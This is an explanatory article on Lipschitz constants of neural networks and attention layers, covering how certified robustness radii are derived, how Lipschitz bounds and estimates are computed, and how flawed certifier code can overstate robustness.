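# Lipschitz constants of neural networks and attention layers: common misconceptions and what they mean for robustness claims

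## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it give a robustness guarantee?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving the input any distance, from any starting point, moves the output at most three times as far. A neural network is a function that turns an image or a piece of text into a list of scores. Machine-learning researchers use Lipschitz constants to prove that a classifier withstands small disturbances, to argue that a network will do well on new data, and to explain why transformers, the networks behind language models, can become unstable in training.

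Interest in disturbances began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. As a partial explanation, they treated the network as a chain of layers and calculated limits on how much each layer could amplify a disturbance. These limits were very large, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the research that followed. That research uses such limits to guarantee robustness, because if the limit is known and small, no small disturbance can change the answer.

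### The definition

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'.$$

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives four examples. The S-shaped function tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its slope at the steepest point, and the linear map $ax$ has a constant of $|a|$. The exponential has no Lipschitz constant because it gets steeper without limit as its input grows. Between 10 and 11 it already rises by almost 38,000. The square root has none either, because it gets steeper without limit as its input approaches zero. A step from 0 to 0.0001 raises the root by 0.01, which is a hundred times the step, and smaller steps give larger ratios.

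Both failures depend on which inputs are allowed. On the interval from 0 to 1, the exponential does have a Lipschitz constant, $e \approx 2.72$. A *global* constant covers all inputs, and a *local* one covers a single input or a stated region around it. The two can differ greatly. For example, tanh has a global constant of 1, but its local constant for inputs above 3 is below 0.01.

The double bars in the definition stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. A Lipschitz constant means little without a stated norm. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image has a constant of 28 (the square root of 784) in l2 and 784 in l-infinity. The l-infinity constant is larger because raising every pixel by 0.01 is a change of only 0.01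 in that norm, but it raises the sum by 7.84.

Any number larger than the Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality. A number proved to be at least as large as the constant is a Lipschitz *bound*, and papers often don't distinguish the two. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) calls every valid number a Lipschitz constant and reserves "minimal Lipschitz constant" for the smallest. This is harmless in a proof, where any valid number works, but it can mislead someone who compares figures across papers. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out that earlier papers list 1 as the constant of both the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The exact l2 constants are 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2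 for softmax, so 1 is only a valid bound.

One can also estimate the constant by trying many pairs of inputs, or measuring the slope at many points, and taking the largest value found. This *estimate* can be below the constant but never above it, so it proves nothing about untested inputs.

### From slopes to layers

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. With many inputs and outputs the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, takes over the role of the slope: close to $x$, the function acts on a tiny displacement almost exactly as multiplication by the matrix $J_f(x)$. The operator norm of a matrix is the most by which it can lengthen a vector, and for a differentiable function the Lipschitz constant is the supremum (the least upper limit) of that norm over all inputs:

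$$L=\sup_x \|J_f(x)\|.$$

A straight line from $x$ to $x'$ can be divided into tiny steps. Each step changes the output by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step, and the lengths add up to the whole distance, so the Lipschitz constant cannot be larger than the supremum of the Jacobian norm. It cannot be smaller either, because for a tiny step from the steepest point in the steepest direction, the ratio of output change to step length comes as close to the supremum as one likes. The argument requires the line to stay within the allowed inputs, which is why Luo and colleagues state the result for convex regions. For functions with kinks, they use the slopes just beside each kink. ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has slopes of 0 and 1 beside its kink, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

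A linear layer $Wx+b$ has Jacobian $W$ at every input, so its Lipschitz constant depends only on $W$. In the l2 norm, the constant is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $W$.

Layers then combine by a simple rule. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_1$, and the second stretches whatever it receives by at most $L_2$, then the two together stretch by at most $L_1L_2$. For a network of linear layers with ReLU between them, this gives

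$$L \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2 .$$

When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the constant of the sum is at most the sum of the branches' constants. A residual block $x+\phi(x)$, which adds its input to a processed copy, therefore has a constant of at most 1 plus that of $\phi$. If every layer in a plain chain has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole chain. Designers of *1-Lipschitz networks* constrain every layer in this way so that the scores can never change by more than the input does.

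The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, and it is usually larger because consecutive layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose the first layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, while the second layer halves the first and triples the second. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the bound is 9, but together they multiply every vector by 1.5, which is the network's actual constant. The bound also requires every layer to have a finite constant. Standard self-attention, the central layer of a transformer, does not have one when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

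### The margin certificate

Brau and colleagues note that a classifier cannot be Lipschitz in the strict sense unless it gives every input the same label, because the label jumps at the border between two classes. The Lipschitz property applies instead to the scores from which the network picks its label. If the last step is a softmax, we can analyze just the scores before it, since softmax does not change which class scores highest.

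Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores, with l2 Lipschitz bound $L$. Let $y$ be the winning class at $x$ and $j$ any other class. Now disturb the input by $\delta$. The winner's score changes by some amount $a$ and the rival's by some amount $b$. These are two entries of the vector $F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|$, so

$$a^2+b^2\le L^2\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The winner's lead over the rival changes by $a-b$. Since $2(a^2+b^2)-(a-b)^2=(a+b)^2$ is never negative,

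$$|a-b|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

The difference of two scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$. The worst case, which gives the full factor of $\sqrt2$, occurs when the winning score falls by exactly as much as the rival score rises.

Call the winner's lead over the runner-up the margin $M$. Every other class trails by at least that much, so after the disturbance the winner still leads each of them by at least $M-\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. That is positive whenever

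$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. No disturbance shorter than this can change the prediction, however it is chosen, though at exactly this distance two scores may tie. Once $L$ is known, computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network and one division.

Suppose a network with $L=1$ scores an image 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", with every other class lower. The margin is 0.7, and dividing it by $\sqrt{2}L \approx 1.414$ gives a radius of about 0.49. Any altered image within that l2 distance of the original is still classified as "cat". If the only proven bound were $L=10$, the same scores would give a radius of 0.049.

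A large margin is not by itself a sign of robustness. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin to 7, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot an example using a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but the margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

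The factor $\sqrt2$ applies in l2. In l-infinity the factor is 2, because the winner's score can fall by the full $L\|\delta\|$ while the rival's rises by the same amount. One can also bound each difference of scores directly, which avoids a general factor. For each rival class, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides the winner's lead by the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between their scores, then keeps the smallest result. A local constant holds only inside its region, so a radius computed this way cannot extend beyond the region's edge. For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the pairwise method gives $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$, the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses this as its standard example of a tight certificate.

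Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first formal lower bounds on the change needed to flip a classifier's decision on a given input. Their guarantee for neural networks covered only those with one hidden layer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the $\sqrt2$ version above and made it practical for large networks by combining it with the layer-by-layer bound. During training, their method adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every wrong class's score before computing the loss, where $c$ is the radius the designer wants. The right class's score must then exceed the others by enough to certify that radius.

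The new training had a large effect on a small network for 28-by-28 images. It raised the median certified l2 radius from 0.012, which allows for changing about nine pixels by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to 1.02. That is slightly more than 0.97, the median distance at which an attack had found adversarial examples for the ordinarily trained network. However, an l2 radius of 1.02 guarantees only 0.036 in l-infinity, since a change of that size in all 784 pixels has an l2 length of about 1.02. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that a slower method, by Kolter and Wong, had certified 0.1 in l-infinity for more than 94% of examples on the same network.

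A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it can be far too low. Tsuzuku and colleagues lay out where the slack comes from (leaving out the constant factor):

$$\frac{M}{\text{bound}}\;\le\;\frac{M}{\text{global constant}}\;\le\;\frac{M}{\text{local constant}}\;\le\;\text{smallest adversarial change}.$$

In the ordinary network, the first gap, between the bound and the constant, was an estimated factor of about 40. The other two were 1.13 and 1.82, so the first accounted for almost all of the total gap. After the new training, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) concludes that such certificates are useful mainly for networks trained with a controlled bound and with certification as part of the training loss. A radius computed afterwards for a network trained without these measures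 is still valid, but it is usually disappointingly small.

### Certified and empirical robust accuracy

To compare whole networks, researchers fix a radius and define the true robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every disturbance up to that size. Computing this share exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so papers report two substitutes.

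*Certified robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the stated size. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, since an input without a sufficient certificate may still be safe. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share that the network still classifies correctly after the attacks that someone tried. Because a better attack may exist, this figure is only an upper bound, which matters in practice. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite Athalye and others, who showed soon after a leading 2018 conference announced its selection that many of the accepted defences did not adequately protect their networks.

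For a given radius and norm, true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 test images have a certificate that covers the radius, and that attacks succeed on 250, counting images the network already misclassified. True robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75%, because the robustness of the other 150 images is unknown.

The condition "at one radius" is easy to overlook because papers often follow the convention of reporting the two figures at different radii. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adjusting the Lipschitz bound during training, reports these results on CIFAR-10 as percentages, with perturbations measured in the l2 norm. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and adversarial training means training on attacked images.

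| Network | Correct, no attack | Correct after AutoAttack, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 36/255 (about 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.95 | 0.28 | none |
| Adversarial training | 86.99 | 61.88 | none |
| Lipschitz bound 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Lipschitz bound 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Lipschitz bound 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |

With a bound of 4, certified accuracy seems to exceed empirical accuracy because the attacks were allowed perturbations more than three times as large as those the certificate covers. Certified accuracy could not be higher if both were measured at the same perturbation size. The two columns are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the same accuracy.

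The table also illustrates Brau and colleagues' distinction between being robust and being certifiable. The adversarially trained network kept 61.88% of its answers right under attack, the best figure in the table. It is probably quite robust, but it has no certificate because this method cannot prove how robust it is. A linear classifier with small margins is the opposite case. Its exact radii follow from a one-line formula, but they are tiny, so the classifier is perfectly certifiable and easy to fool. A poor certified score should not count as evidence of fragility either. For the network with bound 128, only 0.77% of test images had a certified radius of 0.14, yet attacks with a budget of 0.5 failed on about a third of test images.

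### A stable prediction can be wrong

The certified radius does not depend on the true label. It guarantees only that the class with the highest score keeps the highest score nearby, whether or not that class is correct. If the network classifies a cat as a dog by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the label "dog" for every image within the radius. Certified robust accuracy excludes such errors, but calculating it requires test images with known labels. A network in use has no such labels, and a large radius on a new image is not evidence that the classification is correct.

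*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that exploits this by looking for images that the classifier mislabels but certifies with a large radius. The classifier was protected by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the predictions. In one case the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, and the altered one, now with the wrong label, had a radius of 0.24. Both certificates were true. The alteration was large in l2, so it took the image well outside the certified neighbourhood of the original, but people would hardly notice it. Anyone who used the radius to judge how much to trust a label would have trusted the wrong label more.

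A certificate can even cover a region in which the correct class changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small alterations that led human labellers to assign an image to a different class. A certifiably robust model provably kept its old prediction, which was now wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on images altered in this way. A larger certified radius is an improvement only until the region includes images that belong to another class.

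## How are Lipschitz constants computed, and which of the numbers are guarantees?

The certificate formula divides the margin by $\sqrt2\,L$, so the certificate is valid only if the number used for $L$ is an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The "Lipschitz constant" that papers often report for a trained network is almost never the exact value. It is usually either a proved upper bound, which can be thousands of times too large, or the steepest slope that someone found, which may be too small by an unknown amount.

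### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The network $f(x)=M_2\,\mathrm{relu}(M_1x)$ has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. At almost every input, each hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The Jacobian is then $M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1$, where the vector $\sigma$ lists these slopes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all the on/off patterns that some input produces. A computer can check the roughly one million possible patterns of twenty neurons one by one, but a hundred neurons have more than $10^{30}$, which is too many to check.

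*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, maximising $\sigma^\top H\sigma$ when every entry of $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. For any suitable $H$, it constructs a network with a single output that sums the hidden neurons. The squared norm of the network's Jacobian is $\sigma^\top H\sigma$, where $\sigma$ records which hidden neurons are on, and every on-off pattern occurs at some input. A fast algorithm for the network's Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

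Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, but easy for some networks. When inputs have only two or three coordinates, researchers can also measure the slope on a fine grid. For ordinary image classifiers, they have to rely on bounds and estimates.

### How far the product of layer norms overshoots

The most common upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be much larger than the true constant. For example, consider a network that copies its input to two ReLU neurons and subtracts one output from the other. It computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which is 0 for every $x$, so its true constant is 0. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2.

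If we add a bias of −1 to the second neuron of this network, the function becomes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$. It rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we also replace ReLU with the absolute value, we get $|x|-|x-1|$, which has slope 2 between 0 and 1. All three networks have the same weight matrices and therefore the same product bound of 2, which is exact only for the version with absolute values. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) explains that the product is loose because it holds for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and doesn't use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are never negative.

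The slack in the bound multiplies with depth. If each of 50 layers contributes an unnecessary factor of 2, the bound is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times too large. One published bound for a language model is $10^{264}$.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how loose the product is in an idealised case where every layer stretches one direction far more than all others and these directions are random. The product would be exact only if the activations between two layers turned the first layer's most stretched output into the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can only keep or delete coordinates, so it can do very little of this turning. In wide layers, even the best on-off pattern preserves only about $1/\pi$ of the stretch. Five linear layers have four sets of activations between them, so the product is about $\pi^4\approx 97$ times too large.

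They also measured the slack in networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on a function of two variables. With so few inputs, a grid search came close to the true constant. Their own method, SeqLip, improves on the product by looking for the worst on-off pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Steepest slope at data points | Simulated annealing |
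|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 4.36 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 6.77 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 5.4 | 5.27 |
| 10 | 19,248.2 | 2,463.44 | 17.1 | 10.04 | 5.77 |

The product and SeqLip are upper bounds, and the other three columns are lower bounds. Between 4 and 10 layers, the best lower bound grew by a factor of less than 3, while the product grew by a factor of almost 600. At 10 layers the product was over 1,100 times the grid-search value, so a certificate based on the product would be over 1,100 times smaller than the measured slopes suggest it could be. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million. Scaman and Virmaux could only approximate SeqLip for so large a network, and they got about 5 million. They left open how far that is above the true constant, which nobody knew.

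The product can be tight. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, constructed ReLU networks for which it is exact. They aligned the output of each layer's most-stretched direction with the direction the next layer stretches most, and made its coordinates non-negative so that ReLU leaves it unchanged. Training can also remove most of the slack, as it did for Tsuzuku and colleagues.

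### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

A better bound has to use the slopes of the activation functions. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the standard method, LipSDP. Suppose the input of a one-hidden-layer network changes by $\Delta x$. The number going into hidden neuron $i$ then changes by some $\Delta v_i$, and the number coming out by $\Delta z_i$. Because the slope of the activation lies between 0 and 1, $\Delta z_i$ has the same sign as $\Delta v_i$ and is no larger, so

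$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge 0 .$$

Now multiply each of these expressions by a weight $\tau_i\ge0$ of our choice, and look for a number $\rho$ such that

$$\|M_2\Delta z\|^2-\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2+2\sum_i\tau_i\,\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\;\le\;0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, where $\Delta v=M_1\Delta x$. In a real network the sum cannot be negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive. The change in output, $M_2\Delta z$, is therefore at most $\sqrt\rho$ times as long as the change in input, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound.

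The inequality holds for all values exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues, which a computer can check. Finding the smallest $\rho$ that meets such a condition is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also global. Solvers can find the optimum in polynomial time.

For the two-neuron example, $\tau_1=\tau_2=1$ and $\rho=1$ are enough. The left-hand side becomes $-(\Delta x-\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2$, which is never positive, so the bound is 1 instead of 2. This bound is exact for $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ but too large for $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$, because the two functions differ only in a bias and the method uses only the weights.

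LipSDP has three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight $\tau$ per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds a condition for every pair of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues presented LipSDP-Network as the slowest and most accurate, but it is not a valid method. Its extra condition amounts to

$$(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)\,\big((\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)-(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)\big)\ge0 .$$

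When $x$ goes from 0 to 1 in $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, the inputs to both neurons rise by 1, but their outputs rise by 1 and 0, so the expression equals −1. A program that assumes the condition accepts any $\rho$ above zero for this network, so it "proves" a bound arbitrarily close to 0 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For this reason, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses only one weight per neuron, citing counterexamples reported by other researchers. Piat and colleagues still listed LipSDP-Network as a method that gives a "true" upper bound. The versions of LipSDP without pairwise conditions are sound.

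On classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than the earlier methods they tested. They also concluded that the true Lipschitz constants were very close to a simple lower bound, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For ReLU networks, this norm is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input activates every neuron at once. No input activates both neurons in $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$. This function equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the norm of the product is 2.

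The main drawback of semidefinite programming is that it is slow for large networks. On networks with a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but spread over 500 narrow layers. They split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying layer by layer. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out that splitting a network this way helps with depth but not with wide layers.

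Later work has tried to reduce the computation in several ways. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces one big condition with several small ones, which is possible because the large matrix consists mostly of zeros. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods still could not handle practical networks for CIFAR-10, let alone for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, because the standard solvers ran out of memory.

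Wang and colleagues turned the matrix condition into a penalty. Their program, LipDiff, uses gradient descent to minimise the bound plus a large multiple of any positive eigenvalue. It starts from the product bound and gradually improves on it, so a user can stop at any time. They ran it on large ImageNet networks, for which the product had been the only practical bound. To save time, LipDiff can use the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates the largest eigenvalue from below. An underestimate makes the bound slightly too small, so the final figure is a guarantee only after an exact calculation or an allowance for the error.

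Syed and Hu avoid solvers. Any choice of the weights $\tau$ that satisfies the matrix condition gives a valid bound, even if it is not the best choice, and the product of norms corresponds to one such choice. An earlier method, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a better one. It works through the network layer by layer and needs only about one norm calculation per layer. Syed and Hu derive a whole family of such formulas. The tightest one depends on the network, but each gives a valid upper bound, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

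There is probably a limit to how much such methods can improve. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, connected the problem to classical questions about matrix norms. Their results on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate the constant suggest that semidefinite programming is the best possible polynomial-time approach, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold.

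### Estimates from below

Measuring slopes takes much less computation than proving a bound, but it is hard to tell how much a search has missed. In the 10-layer network from the table, the steepest slope at any of the data points was 10.04. Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually settles on promising regions, found only 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1. A grid is impossible for images, since even ten positions per pixel would give $10^{784}$ inputs for MNIST. When Piat and colleagues tried random sampling on their networks with a known constant of 1, its accuracy depended on the dimension of the input. Those networks reach this constant only along a single ray, which random samples are unlikely to hit in many dimensions.

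For smooth functions, one can search for steeper slopes by gradient ascent, as Luo and colleagues did to check their constants for activation functions. This fails for ReLU networks because their slope is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders, so the slope itself has no gradient to follow.

Some methods are meant to give an upper bound but do not guarantee one. Piat and colleagues call the results "false" upper bounds. SeqLip gives a proven upper bound if the program finds the worst on-off pattern for each pair of layers. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern and return too small a number. In their tests, the error was at most 1% wherever they could check it. On the networks Piat and colleagues tested, a greedy version was often wrong, while a version with a different search method came close to the correct value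 of 1.

The best-known estimate for large classifiers is the CLEVER score, from the 2018 paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The method samples gradients of the difference between two class scores around an input and records the largest in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate. The extrapolation may correct for some steep places the samples missed, but Fazlyab and colleagues note that the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

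Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that the score is inflated by gradient masking, in which a network has tiny gradients at most inputs even though its output still changes a lot over short distances. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sampled Lipschitz constant is then zero and the estimated radius is infinite, but an attacker who changes pixels by whole levels can fool the network as easily as without the rounding. Attacks that follow the gradient can fail for the same reason, so a failed attack and a high score can both wrongly suggest that a network is robust.

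In the certificate formula, too small a value of $L$ gives too large a radius. For a classifier with a margin of 1 and the 10-layer row of the table, the annealing estimate of 5.77 gives a radius of 0.12. The slope of 17.1, which the network reaches somewhere, gives 0.04. The radius of 0.12 might still be safe at a particular input, but the formula no longer proves it. Even 0.04 is not proved, because the grid may have missed a steeper slope. The proved radii are 0.0003 from SeqLip and 0.00004 from the product.

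The lower bound may be more useful than the upper bound for describing a network, though not for certifying it. Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the simplest lower and upper bounds across many architectures and datasets, and reported a "remarkable fidelity" of the lower bound. The steepest slope one finds tends to be close to the true constant, and most of the gap between the two bounds arises because the upper one is too high. The small networks in the table show the same pattern. At 10 layers, the steepest slope at the data points was too low by a factor of about 1.7, while the product was too high by a factor of about 1,100. A factor of 1.7 hardly matters when comparing two networks whose constants differ tenfold, but it is enough to invalidate a certificate.

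### Errors in the code

Even a proved formula can give a wrong number if it is implemented carelessly. For example, programs have to approximate the spectral norm because there is no simple formula for it.

The usual method for computing the spectral norm of a matrix $M$ is power iteration. It starts with a random vector $v$, multiplies it repeatedly by $M^\top M$, and rescales it each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $M$ stretches most, and the program returns $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. By definition, $M$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the result approaches the norm from below. For example, if a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 1 and the other by 0.99, ten rounds starting from an equal mixture of the two give 0.996 instead of 1. If 50 layers had the same error, the product of their computed norms would be 18% too low. In an ordinary network, the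 product bound is loose enough that this lower value would still exceed the true Lipschitz constant, but it may not in a network trained to have a tight bound.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix $M$ from above. It replaces $M$ with $M^\top M$ and repeats this on the result, squaring the spectral norm each round. After $n$ rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and takes its $2^n$-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is a valid upper bound after any number of rounds. For a 128-by-128 matrix, the Frobenius norm can be up to about 11 times the spectral norm, but after 11 rounds the root reduces the overestimate to at most 0.12%.

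Another mistake is to compute the wrong norm for a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. The matrix of the whole operation is enormous, so some programs rearrange the kernel into a small matrix and compute the norm of that instead. If a 3-by-3 kernel consists of nine ones, the rearranged kernel is a row of nine ones, with norm 3. But on a large, evenly grey image the layer multiplies nearly every pixel by 9, and its true norm is close to 9. With ten such layers, the product of the computed norms would be too small by a factor of almost 60,000. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel appears in at most nine windows, so $\sqrt9=3$ times the norm of the rearranged kernel is a valid upper bound.

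Standard deep-learning software can also run power iteration on the actual convolution $f$ without writing out its matrix $M$, because the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$ is exactly $M^\top Mx$, as Scaman and Virmaux showed. The estimate still approaches the norm from below. More recent methods compute the norm of a convolution exactly, and Gram iteration also has a version for convolutions.

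Finally, the proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the code of a well-known certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson and found three ways to make it certify predictions that were not robust.

The most striking flaw involved power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length before rescaling the vector. When a layer's weights are very small, this addition can be larger than the length itself, so the vector shrinks every round and the computed norm comes out too low. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which left its Lipschitz constants essentially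 unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

Another flaw was that the code certified the prediction at any radius if all classes had equal scores, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining flaw came from rounding. For weights of around $10^{-38}$, near the smallest size that the usual number format stores at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certified everything. An attacker could use the flaws in the norm calculation to publish a fragile model that passes as robust.

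Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. When it rounds a number to save time, it tracks the error and adds it to the bound. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

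The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. The proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds at every step, so its scores differ slightly from the ones the proof covers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes attacks that exploit this kind of rounding error.

### A Lipschitz bound from averaging over noise

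Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, avoids the problem of analysing the network's layers. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets a particular label, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, which is Gaussian, in each coordinate. However erratic the network is, $g$ changes slowly. If the input moves by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The vote can change only because of the part that does not overlap, which gives

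$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

This Lipschitz bound depends only on the noise, and with $\sigma=0.5$ it is about 0.8. A label with 90% of the vote keeps its majority as long as it loses less than 40 percentage points, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.5. A more careful calculation by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gives a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the winner's share of the vote and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In this example, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, which may be as fragile as before.

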